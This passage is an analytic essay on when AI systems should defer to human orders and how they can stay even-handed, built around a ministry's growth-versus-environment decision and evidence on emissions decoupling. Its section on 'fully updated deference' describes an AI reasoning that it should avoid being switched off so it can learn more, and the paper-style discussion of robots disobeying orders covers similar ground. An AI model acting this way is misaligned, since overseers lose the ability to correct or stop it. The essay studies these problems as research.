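In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) measured this trade-off in a repeated game. In each round a person gives an order, and the robot either follows it or uses all her orders so far to infer what she really wants and does that instead. They define the *autonomy advantage* as the average extra value the robot obtains compared with following the order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. The best possible robot has a positive advantage whenever the person is less than perfectly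 rational, and as it learns, it increasingly obeys only her good orders.

These results assume that the robot has the right model of the person. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed from the robot's model some features that the person cared about. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A budget system that can represent only income and emissions may therefore treat an order to protect a fishing town's way of life as a mistake.

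Milli and colleagues also designed a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many of them its own method would have followed. If it would have followed too few, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, robots with this safeguard did better than those without it when their models were missing features, and equally well when they weren't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

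The paper's simulated person makes random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many orders. A minister who is too optimistic about decoupling makes the same mistake every time. Observing more of her orders won't correct it, and a system that treats her mistakes as random could wrongly conclude that she cares mostly about income.

Even rare mistakes can remove the incentive to defer. Neth changes the hotel example so that the robot is already fairly confident Alice will want the hotel, with its value to her ranging from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, while asking and following her answer has an expected value of 40.5 if the answer is always accurate. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants, because the robot mishears her or she deceives herself, booking without asking is better. Hearing her answer still does no harm,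 but committing to act on it lowers the expected value. At an error rate of 2%, the robot would book the hotel whatever she said.

Neth adds that agents that depart from standard expected-value reasoning are not guaranteed to defer, since some of them will turn down free information. His examples include agents that give extra weight to the worst case and agents with imprecise credences. Designers might choose either feature for a system that must handle deep uncertainty about growth, but they would then need some other reason to expect it to consult people.

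### People who cannot rank the options

A person's choices can look mistaken when they aren't. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who judges by several standards and so can't rank some options. If she has to choose between them anyway, she may choose differently on different days. An AI that assumes she has a single ranking will treat these reversals as errors, and the more errors it finds, the less reason it has to defer to her.

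Suppose the minister, asked every quarter to choose between income and a clean river, picks income in spring and the river in autumn. The system might average the two answers and stop consulting her. Benavoli and colleagues would let her say she can't compare the options, so the system learns that the question is unsettled and hers to decide. They point out that the usual way of training language models on human preferences doesn't allow this, because raters must pick one answer.

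They also tested how much it matters for an AI to represent its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulated games, an AI learned what a person wanted from 30 slightly unreliable choices. When it kept only a single best estimate of her preferences, it never deferred to her. With three methods that tracked uncertainty, it deferred in some games. A ministry could apply this by refusing any system that gives a single estimate of what ministers want without indicating how unsure it is.

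### When the system has little left to learn from people

If uncertainty is the reason for deferring, the reason weakens as the system learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the difficulty.

1. An AI thinks that one of three utility functions is the right one, and has begun to act mainly on the first.
2. Its programmers move to switch it off. It infers that the first function is wrong, and divides its credence equally between the other two.
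3. It believes that the programmers know which of these is right and will pursue it reasonably well. No single outcome is good by both functions, so it expects more from letting them take over than from a compromise of its own.
4. But it has another option. It can avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function more effectively than they could.

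An AI that can do this has no reason to accept being switched off at the end, and if it foresees this, it has a reason to resist now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a version of the problem in their original paper. Their result assumes that the robot learns what the person wants only from her decision about the switch.

Arbital accepts that an AI which has really learned what people want doesn't need an off switch. But it points out that the AI must start with a range of possibilities that includes the right answer and have a way of learning that finds it, and that as of 2017 nobody had a credible formal proposal for either. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. This uncertainty gives it a reason to find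 out about colours, but not to reconsider the paperclips.

In the ministry, this stage could arrive quickly. Once the system is confident of the minister's value standard, it can learn something new from her orders only if she has evidence about decoupling that it lacks. If it also trusts its own forecasts, it will calculate that consulting her is a waste of time. This argument for deference therefore protects her less as the system becomes more capable.

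Another approach is to make deference a rule that doesn't depend on what the system still has to learn. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving an instruction to shut down *lexical priority*, meaning that no gain on the system's other tasks could outweigh it. This seems right for orders to stop, which usually leave people time to reconsider, although stopping payments in the middle of a crisis could itself do harm. Lexical priority is harder to defend for orders to act. If a minister's order to push had it, the system would carry out the order even after the evidence for slow decoupling had become overwhelming.

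### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, proposed that a very powerful AI should do what we would want "if we knew more", thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*. The proposal is attractive when a minister is mistaken about decoupling, because she presumably wants her orders to rest on true beliefs.

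But nobody in a live dispute has the knowledge that a fully informed minister would have. With the environment standard, she would choose push if decoupling is fast and restrain if it is slow. The system doesn't know which is true, so it has to weigh the two cases by its own credence. At 50% it restrains, as it would if it had taken only the real minister's value standard and ignored her view of the facts. Extrapolating her wishes therefore adds no independent check on the system's forecast, and it removes an existing one, the real minister's ability to object.

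Yudkowsky's proposal allows for changes in people's standards as well as their factual beliefs. Someone might care more about a forest, for example, after learning how it works. According to Arbital, the proposal is informal and probably can't be written as a simple function of what an AI observes. A more practical version would be for the system to ask the minister what she would order if she learned that decoupling was slow, and record her answer before the evidence comes in.

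### Delegating some decisions and keeping others

The minister also has to decide which judgements to hand over. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) analyse when someone should delegate to an AI whose beliefs and values both differ from hers. They consider how accurate its beliefs are, how close its values are to hers, and its *reach*, the range of choices it can access.

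Delegating every possible decision requires a great deal. Even if the AI shares her values, she must *totally trust* its beliefs:

$$E[X \mid E_{AI}(X) \ge t\,] \;\ge\; t$$

for every quantity $X$ and threshold $t$. In words, if she learns that the AI expects $X$ to be at least $t$, she must come to expect the same. A minister who hears that the system puts fast decoupling at 50%, and stays at 95%, doesn't trust it in this sense. By her own lights there must then be some decision that she would do better to keep, and the choice about growth is one. If the AI's values may differ from hers as well, the conditions are stricter still. After learning what it believes and wants, she would have to share all its strict preferences between actions.

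Delegating only some decisions can be sensible with much less agreement. In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice must decide whether to open it. She averages 2 by always opening it. Bob can look inside another box first, which rules out one of the three values. If he shared her values, he would average 2.33 for her. But he is equally likely to value an opened box at 4 points more or 3 points less than she does, so he makes some choices that she wouldn't. She averages only 1.92 by delegating to him, so she should make the decision herself. Delegating would be worthwhile if Bob were slightly better informed or slightly less biased.

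By the same reasoning, the minister could let the system choose among small energy-research grants, where its knowledge helps and a bad choice would do little harm, while still deciding on the growth target herself. But a system that can trade or negotiate at great speed may face choices that no official would have faced, some of them much worse. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn by trial and error when to delegate, but note that this works less well as the stakes rise.

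### Whose judgement counts

The minister has authority, but citizens disagree about growth too, and the system's defaults will affect all of them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of deciding what norms an AI should follow. One relies on moral theories and experts, and the other gives a say to everyone the AI affects.

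One argument for deciding democratically is that it might produce better decisions. People often know better than experts what is good for them, and large groups can be surprisingly accurate. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. Voters who get their facts from the same newspaper don't meet the independence condition. With 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right only 45% of the time, the figure falls to about 16%. The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum see a tension in this, because doubt about whether moral questions have correct answers is one reason people turn to democracy. The question of how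 fast decoupling happens does have a correct answer, but most voters have little evidence on questions of that kind.

The other part of the case concerns coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its makers have imposed their values on the user, though Steingrüber and Baum argue that this isn't coercion as long as she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. They suggest that experts could avoid coercion by keeping differently aligned systems available. This works for shopping assistants, but nobody can opt out of the national budget, so the demand for democratic control is much stronger for a system used by a finance ministry.

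Critics of the democratic approach ask what justifies its rules, since equal votes and open debate are also moral commitments, which some of the people affected may reject. People may also agree on too little to guide a system. Experts might justify their choices by a rule for moral uncertainty, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither approach may be enough alone, and suggest combining expert judgement with public participation. For growth, a natural division would be for experts to report on decoupling and elected representatives to weigh income against nature.

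That division can overturn the result of an ordinary vote. Suppose parliament has three parties of equal size. The first holds the environment standard and is 95% confident of fast decoupling, so it wants to push. The second holds the income standard, is 55% confident, and also wants to push. The third holds the environment standard and is 50% confident, so it wants to restrain. In a vote on policy, push wins two to one. But two of the three parties hold the environment standard, and the median estimate is 55%. With that standard and that estimate, restrain scores 64.5, hedge 63.75 and push 44. A system that worked out the policy from citizens' values and a typical estimate of the facts would therefore recommend restrain, which two-thirds of parliament had voted against. Before the system can defer to parliament, parliament has to decide whether it is giving the system a policy or a value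 standard.

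## Informing people without holding the goal

A parliament that makes its own decision about growth still needs someone to tell it what the evidence shows. On the fifth view, the system should provide this information without favouring or opposing growth. It should state the evidence with as much confidence as it deserves, separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, and leave the conclusion to whoever asked.

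One argument for this view is that a system that isn't pursuing growth has no plan for the economy to advance by leaving inconvenient studies out of the minister's brief. It might still slant the brief, because training can give a model leanings of its own or a habit of telling people what they want to hear.

Another argument concerns scale. A columnist who favours growth is one voice among many, but millions of voters may ask the same model the same question. If the model nudged them all in the wrong direction, they would share the same error, and a majority vote couldn't correct it.

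### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) also make the scale argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They worry that a model talking to so many people could make those people's views more alike. On political and social topics, they want Claude by default to give balanced information in neutral terms and to make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions, just as most professionals who deal with the public don't. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives.

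They don't accept vagueness as balance. Claude should express exactly as much confidence as it has, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. They call giving a deliberately noncommittal answer to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and treat it as a breach of honesty. They also count selective emphasis as a form of deception. Claude may decline to share an opinion, but it may not be vague about the facts to avoid revealing one.

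Askell and colleagues want Claude to approach ethics as an open field of inquiry, with calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions and the same humility it would bring to a question in physics. They admit that this isn't fully neutral between philosophies. The constitution also lists driving economic growth "in a way that could lift billions out of poverty" among the good things Claude could do. Most supporters of degrowth could accept that sentence, since their target is rich economies, but it shows that a developer can ask for even-handedness and still have a view.

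OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organising it around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Objectivity remains the default. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* ("OpenAI updates its code of conduct for GPT models") that users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what a user would like.

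Anthropic and OpenAI would want similar answers to most questions about growth, but they differ more in how they try to get them. Anthropic prefers to cultivate judgement and character, while OpenAI relies on principles ranked by who may override them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the latest revision has widened this difference. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases.

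The two companies also differ in how much they want a model to care about outcomes. Anthropic wants Claude to care about humanity and the world. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. A passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". OpenAI is therefore closer to the fifth view in principle, since its models are supposed to have no programme for society. Anthropic asks for restraint from a model that is meant to have values. That restraint is harder to verify from outside, but the values give the model its own reason to speak up about a disaster.

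Neither document guarantees how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet the new Spec, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests that measure how well the models follow it. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access models and also has specialised models that don't fully fit it, so a finance ministry would need to ask which kind it was buying.

### Measuring even-handedness

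Anthropic tests for political bias with pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposite sides. For growth, one prompt might ask for an essay in favour of pursuing it and the other for an essay against. The prompts in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* vary by topic and by task, because a model could be fair when summarising a debate and unfair when writing a speech. The published version has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* from Stephen's Lighthouse. Another language model grades the replies on whether the model handled both requests equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing perspectives, and whether it refused.

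*Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports that in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% for even-handedness and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 94%, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced all four. The scores also depend on the grader, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces this partly to GPT-5 passing pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Sonnet 4.5's stricter grading seems right, because giving one side a polite non-answer is a common form of unfairness, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic's own models hadn't scored near the top.

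OpenAI tests for bias in open-ended conversations meant to resemble ordinary use. The test checks whether a model talks as if it had political opinions of its own, amplifies a user's emotional language, or covers only one side of a contested topic. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI found less bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* leaves web search out of the test because separate systems find and select the sources. This is a serious gap for the ministry, because a system that reads the literature on decoupling could describe each paper fairly and still mislead ministers through its choice of papers.

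*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* criticises OpenAI for never defining bias. Anthropic concedes that there is no consensus on how to define or measure bias.

Buyers are also setting terms. The Trump administration has campaigned against what it considers "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025), and its July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and supporters of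 those policies would not call that example neutral. On a plain reading, a model with a hidden preference for GDP would break the second principle, but it would comply if it showed the official using it how much weight it gave GDP.

### When equal treatment misleads

Suppose there are five independent studies of decoupling, each four times as likely to reach its result if that result is true as if it is false. Four favour fast decoupling and one favours slow. A minister who starts out 50% confident in fast decoupling and reads all five should end up about 98% confident. If a fair-minded system instead gives her one study from each side, the two cancel out and she stays at 50%.

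By the environment standard, this changes her decision. At 50%, restrain is the best option, with an expected value of 65. At 98%, push is best, and restrain scores nearly 19 points lower. The brief described both studies accurately and gave them equal space, but it left her nearly 19 points worse off by her own standard. This is false balance, which people usually raise about climate science, where it favours those who deny a problem, but it can equally favour caution.

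Paired prompts can't detect whether a model misreports the balance of evidence. A model that writes equally good essays for and against fast decoupling will do well on such a test whether the studies split four to one or evenly. Two good essays are what a student preparing for a debate needs, but a minister who asks which side the evidence supports needs to know how the studies split.

The remedy is to decide how much space a view gets separately from how much confidence to express in it. A system can explain the minority position fully, in terms its supporters would accept, and still report that most of the evidence is against it. Askell and colleagues allow for this by asking for several perspectives only where consensus is lacking. But someone has to judge whether consensus exists, and in the dispute over growth, people disagree about that too. A system that declares a question settled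 too early will mislead people as badly as one that never treats any question as settled. Giving a probability with a range avoids having to classify every question as settled or unsettled.

### Splitting a mixed claim

An AI can't treat the statement "growth is sustainable" fairly as it stands, because it combines several claims. Suppose a country's output rises by 3% a year while its emissions fall by 1%. Two economists who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether this growth is sustainable, one saying it is because the damage is shrinking and the other saying it isn't because the damage is shrinking too slowly.

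If the system treats the claim as purely factual, it will have to tell one of them that he is misinformed. If it treats the claim as a matter of values, it will have no grounds to correct a third person who insists that emissions are rising. It needs to separate at least these questions:

- What has happened to output and to each kind of damage so far? (fact)
- How fast is the damage likely to fall if growth continues? (a forecast, so also fact, but much less certain)
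- How much harm would follow from that path? (fact)
- How much harm is acceptable in return for the extra income? (value)

The word "sustainable" makes the other questions depend implicitly on the last one, as "fast enough" does in the worked example. Someone who sets a stricter limit on damage than a colleague does needs faster decoupling before calling it fast enough, so she can assign a lower probability to "fast decoupling" even if their forecasts are identical. The system should therefore state the limit whenever it states the probability.

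### An answer to "should our country pursue growth?"

Suppose an official puts this question to the ministry's system, which estimates the chance of fast decoupling at 70% and can defend anything from 60% to 85%. A good answer might read:

> It depends partly on whether environmental damage can fall fast enough, while the economy grows, to stay within the limits set out in the ministry's climate plan. It probably can. The chance is about 70%, though a reasonable reading of the studies could put it between 60% and 85%. It also depends on how much income the country should give up for a healthier environment, which is a question of value that no study can settle. Promoting growth is the best option if income matters most, and promoting growth under an emissions cap is best if the environment matters most. Both results hold across the whole range of estimates. Giving the two equal weight favours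 the cap at 70%, but too narrowly to rely on. Holding growth back isn't the best option by either standard, though it would become the best for someone who puts the environment first if the chance fell below about 57%. Some economists think GDP is the wrong target and would aim directly at jobs, health and emissions. Which of these standards is closest to the government's priorities? The comparison can also use a different mix, or a stricter limit on damage.

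A supporter of degrowth may object that this answer takes a side, because her preferred policy doesn't come first by either standard. The answer does reject a policy on the evidence, as informative answers sometimes must. Saying only that there are good arguments on both sides would have avoided offense, but it wouldn't have told the official anything new. The supporter can also see which number the ranking depends on, and can dispute it without having to work out the system's politics.

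If the official then asks which policy the system would choose, it should decline under the fifth view. Declining isn't epistemic cowardice when the rest of the answer is this specific, since she already has everything except someone else's judgment of how to weigh the considerations. The system also doesn't endorse a standard by working out what follows from it. Askell and colleagues similarly say that Claude can explain what a tarot card means without vouching for tarot, as long as the framework is clear from context.

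Reporting results under several standards works best when the standards partly agree:

| Chance of fast decoupling | Best by the income standard | Best by the environment standard |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Hedge (66) | Restrain (67) |
| 70% | Push (82) | Hedge (67.5) |
| 95% | Push (97) | Push (76) |

At 95% the system can recommend push without taking any position on values, and at 30% it can at least rule push out. But with ten standards instead of two, such a table would often rule out none of the options, and a busy minister might pick the one at the top.

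Asking the user for her standard is difficult because few people know how much income they would trade for nature, and the wording of the question can influence the answer. A question about a particular river and a particular number of jobs is easier to answer than one about "the environment", but the choice of river also affects what people say. A minister's answer, unlike a private user's, commits people who may disagree with it.

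### When the system has to act

In the stronger version of the example, the system awards investment grants, so it must approve or refuse each one and can't finish with a question. A judge writing on Verfassungsblog (2026) describes neutrality as a task rather than anyone's natural state, because nobody can decide between parties without values. That applies at least as well to a program that allocates public money.

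Some apparently neutral procedures produce bad results. If the system chose among push, hedge and restrain at random, with the chance of fast decoupling at 50%, it would average about 59 by the income standard and 56 by the environment standard. Hedging scores 70 and 62.5, so choosing at random is worse by both standards. Continuing last year's budget isn't neutral either, because that budget reflects last year's ministers' policy on growth.

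Equal weights are the most tempting default. Suppose a factory scores 9 out of 10 for income and 2 for the environment, and a wetland project scores 3 and 7. With equal weights, the factory wins by 5.5 to 5. If the environment gets more than about 55% of the weight, the wetland wins. The ministry may never have considered whether the weight should be 50% or 55%, yet that choice decides which project gets the money. The length of the forecast can matter as much, because a ten-year appraisal will include most of the factory's wages but miss much of its pollution.

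Under OpenAI's rules, a model acting for someone should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Mowshowitz notes that the October revision made this a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. If pollution counts as a side effect of a grant, an official could tell the system to stop mentioning it. A ministry that wanted a neutral system would need to prevent that in its own rules.

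Defenders of the fifth view can reply that the system can use the weights without choosing them. Ministers can set, publish and change them, and the system can list every default it relied on next to each award. To consult the public about its own defaults, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review how models behave on value-laden questions. It changed parts of the Spec as a result and declined some other changes because of practical difficulties. All the participants could read English and about a third lived in the United States, so they didn't represent the world's population. Parliament has a much better claim than a panel like this to set the weights for a national budget.

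With this reply, the fifth view holds unchanged only for advice, and for action it becomes a version of the fourth. A system that distributes money by parliament's weights has a goal while it works, even though the goal is someone else's and the system wouldn't defend it in conversation.

The system can act and still stay close to neutral if it awards the grants that rank highly under every standard parliament takes seriously, turns down those that rank poorly under all of them, and sends the rest to an official with an explanation of the disagreement. The factory and wetland applications would both go to her. She can think about each case if she gets twenty a quarter, but with two thousand she will accept the order in which the system lists them, and its defaults will again determine who gets funded. Applicants also go without the grant money while she decides, and a project that needs to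 start in spring may not survive the wait.

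## How much of the growth dispute is still open

On any of the five views, somebody has to judge whether environmental damage can fall fast enough while the economy grows. The worked example gives this a single probability, but in the research it is several claims, some more doubtful than others. Few people who follow the data now deny that some growing economies have cut their carbon emissions. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall is due to imports, whether it is fast enough, whether material use and harm to wildlife are falling too, and whether rich countries gain much from extra income.

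### Growing economies with falling emissions

ECIU's *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025) covers 113 countries, which produce more than 97% of world GDP and 93% of emissions. ECIU, the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, is a British think tank that supports net-zero policies. For each country it calculates an index:

$$DI = \frac{E_n/E_0}{Y_n/Y_0}$$

Here $E$ is CO2 emissions, $Y$ is GDP, and the subscripts mark the last and first years of the period. A value below 1 means emissions grew more slowly than GDP. Between 2015 and 2023, 43 countries decoupled absolutely, up from 32 between 2006 and 2015. Those 43 countries produce 46.3% of world GDP and 36.1% of emissions.

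Green's press release for ECIU, *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*, leads with a figure twice as large. The larger figure adds 40 countries, including China and India, where emissions were still rising but more slowly than GDP. An index that compares two years can also mislead if either year is unusual. ECIU repeated the analysis with shifted periods, and the share of emissions from absolutely decoupled economies changed by only a few percentage points.

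Counts that use other tests are similar. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, lists 40 economies that significantly cut their fossil CO2 between 2016 and 2025 while growing, up from 22 in the decade before. *World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions* puts 49 of 164 countries in groups where emissions per person have recently moved in the opposite direction to income. A country could also pass this second test by getting poorer while its emissions rose, and the 49 include North Korea and Burundi.

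*Modeling Absolute CO2–GDP Decoupling in the Context of the Global Energy Transition* (Teruel-Gutiérrez, Fernandes da Anunciação and Teruel-Sánchez, 2026) counts single years instead. In about 27% of its observations, GDP rose while emissions inside the country fell. But the paper reports 5,232 observations from 79 countries over 25 years, and one observation per country per year would give at most 1,975, so the percentage needs checking before anyone relies on it. The paper's more useful finding is that adding renewable energy isn't enough for absolute decoupling unless the share of fossil fuels also falls.

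The world as a whole hasn't yet done what these countries have. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a 0.4% fall in fossil emissions for the year, but the uncertainty range includes a small rise, and the Iran conflict probably explains much of the drop in oil use. It projects that total CO2 emissions, including those from deforestation and peat fires, will rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet about two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, so fossil fuels still meet some of it.

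If total CO2 emissions fell three years in a row while the world economy grew, and no oil shock explained the falls, that would be strong evidence that absolute decoupling has begun worldwide. The earliest this could appear is in the carbon budget for 2029.

### Counting imports

A country can cut its own emissions by closing its steelworks and buying steel from abroad. Consumption-based accounts correct for this by assigning emissions to the country that uses the goods. The correction can be large. Romania's greenhouse gas emissions fell by 75% between 1990 and 2023, and The Guardian presented this as a possible break between growth and emissions. Parrique (2026), in *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, replies that emissions halved when the communist economy collapsed in the 1990s, and that this was not green growth. When imports are counted, emissions per person rose from 3.6 tonnes in 1999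 to 4.1 tonnes in 2023.

Romania is not typical of the countries that have decoupled, however. ECIU's study uses consumption-based data, so its 43 countries count as decoupled even with imports included. Vogel and Hickel, who are among the best-known critics of green growth, start their own study, *Is green growth happening?* (2023), from 11 rich countries whose consumption-based emissions had fallen while their economies grew. They accept that emissions fell but argue that they fell too slowly.

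Disputes about single countries often depend on which years are compared. ECIU classes Ireland as decoupling absolutely in both periods it examines, 2006–2015 and 2015–2023. Parrique cites a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues that covers 1995 to 2023 and finds no sustained absolute decoupling. Irish emissions rose until the 2008 financial crisis and then fell back to roughly their 1995 level, so both descriptions fit the same data. Zhao and colleagues also replaced GDP with a measure of national income that excludes money that multinationals merely pass through Ireland, which makes Irish growth look much slower.

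Only an error that reversed dozens of national accounts at once would now overturn the general claim. For borderline countries, consumption-based data up to 2030 should show whether the falls have lasted. ECIU's 2025 study had data only up to 2023, so the 2030 figures should be available by about 2032.

### The speed that climate targets require

Emissions equal output multiplied by emissions per unit of output. Let $g$ be the growth of output in a year, $d$ the fall in emissions per unit of output, and $r$ the cut in total emissions. Then

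$$(1+g)(1-d) = 1-r$$

A 5% yearly cut requires a $d$ of 5% if the economy doesn't grow and 6.9% if it grows by 2% a year. According to some forecasts, advanced AI could raise growth to 10% a year, and $d$ would then have to be 13.6%.

How large $r$ must be depends on how much warming people will accept. CSIRO puts the CO2 that the world can still emit at 150 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, 510 billion for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C. If yearly emissions are now $E$ and fall by the same percentage every year for ever, all future emissions add up to $E(1-r)/r$. Setting that sum equal to the remaining budget $B$ gives

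$$r = \frac{E}{E+B}$$

With $E$ at 43.3 billion tonnes, the three limits require very different speeds:

| Warming limit | Yearly cut in emissions, and *d* with no growth | *d* with 2% growth | *d* with 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 4.0% | 5.9% | 12.7% |
| 1.7°C | 7.8% | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| 1.5°C | 22.4% | 23.9% | 29.5% |

Removing CO2 from the air would permit slower cuts, and any delay in starting would require faster ones.

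The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) no longer considers it possible to keep warming below 1.5°C throughout. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) describes the most ambitious path UNEP still considers possible, in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and later falls. Greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, or about 5.8% a year. With 2% growth, that requires a $d$ of 7.6%. If every country kept its current pledges in full, emissions would fall by 11–15% over the decade, or 1.2–1.6% a year.

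### The speed so far

ECIU's *Paris Agreement at ten* reports that world emissions per dollar of output have fallen by 21% since 2015, or about 2.5% a year. To follow UNEP's path, they would have to fall about three times as fast with 2% economic growth, and more than twice as fast with none. If the rate of decline, $d$, stayed at 2.5%, the world economy would have to shrink by 3.4% a year to follow that path, leaving it almost 30% smaller by 2035. Supporters of degrowth want only rich economies to contract, so they also need much faster decoupling.

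If growth rose to 10% while $d$ stayed at 2.5%, emissions would rise by more than 7% a year and double in about ten years. Advanced AI would have to speed up decoupling about fivefold just to keep the 2°C limit achievable.

The 11 countries Vogel and Hickel studied, which include Germany, France and the United Kingdom, would take over 200 years to cut emissions by 95% at the rates they had achieved, according to Down To Earth's *Missing green growth*. That corresponds to a cut of no more than about 1.5% a year. By then the countries would have emitted 27 times their fair share of the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C. The researchers conclude that no rich country has achieved anything that deserves to be called green growth, according to the University of Leeds' *Green growth not happening in high-income countries*.

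The 200 years are best read as a vivid way of expressing a low speed, since nobody expects a trend from the 2010s to continue for two centuries. The argument depends more on "fair share". Suppose a country has 1% of the world's people and produces 3% of its emissions. If countries divide the 2°C budget in proportion to current emissions, this country has to cut by 4% a year, like everyone else. If they divide it by population, it has to cut by about 11% a year. Both figures use the same emissions data, and they differ because of a judgement about justice.

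Other choices also affect whether growth counts as green. In 2018, Stoknes and Rockström proposed that growth is genuinely green if GDP per tonne of CO2 rises by about 5% a year, a rate they considered consistent with limiting warming to 2°C. Some Nordic countries appeared to meet this standard when only emissions within their borders were counted. *Evaluating decoupling Evidence* (Requena-i-Mora and Brockington, 2026) recounts how Tilsted and colleagues then showed that such results depend heavily on whether the test includes imports, which temperature limit and years it uses, and how it divides the carbon budget.

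World emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. On UNEP's path, they would fall to about 48 billion by 2030 and 32 billion by 2035. UNEP publishes its estimate for each year in the following autumn, so its figures for 2030 and 2035 should arrive in late 2031 and late 2036. If emissions meet these milestones while the world economy grows, green growth will have passed its hardest test. Missing them won't prove green growth impossible, because results under weak policies are poor evidence of what strong policies could achieve.

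Extrapolating past speeds is also risky because solar and wind power have kept growing faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). People who forecast slow decoupling based on slow adoption of solar power would have been wrong repeatedly. But all that solar power has so far produced a $d$ of only 2.5%.

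### Whether a smaller economy would cut emissions faster

The speed formula treats growth and decoupling as separate numbers, but each may affect the other. This was the main point of dispute in a 2026 exchange between two economists. In *Degrowth as climate policy*, Jonathan Aldred of the University of Cambridge argued that slower growth leaves firms with less to invest in clean technology and governments with less tax revenue to spend on it. He wrote that anyone who thinks GDP can shrink without slowing decoupling needs a specific argument. Zero growth with 10% decoupling and a 6% contraction with 4% decoupling would both cut emissions by about 10% a year, and he saw no obvious reason to think the first less realistic.

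Parrique accepts the demand for an argument and offers two. The first is that growth also pays for motorways and oil wells, so it speeds up decoupling only if clean investment crowds out dirty investment. The second is that labour, land and materials limit a transition, not money. A country that stops making sport utility vehicles frees factories and engineers to make solar panels. But someone still has to ensure that they are used that way, because a car plant can close without anyone opening a solar factory in its place, as happens in an ordinary recession.

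The formula shows how strong the effect that worries Aldred would have to be. Suppose $d$ depends on $g$. Slower growth still cuts emissions faster in the same year as long as

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{\mathrm{d}g} < \frac{1-d}{1+g}$$

With growth at 2% and decoupling at 2.5%, the right-hand side is about 0.96. Slower growth would therefore raise emissions only if each percentage point of lost growth reduced decoupling by almost a full point. That is a large effect when decoupling is only 2.5% a year. But the condition covers only one year, and a cancelled research programme might slow decoupling for decades. Aldred's worry is more plausible over that longer period.

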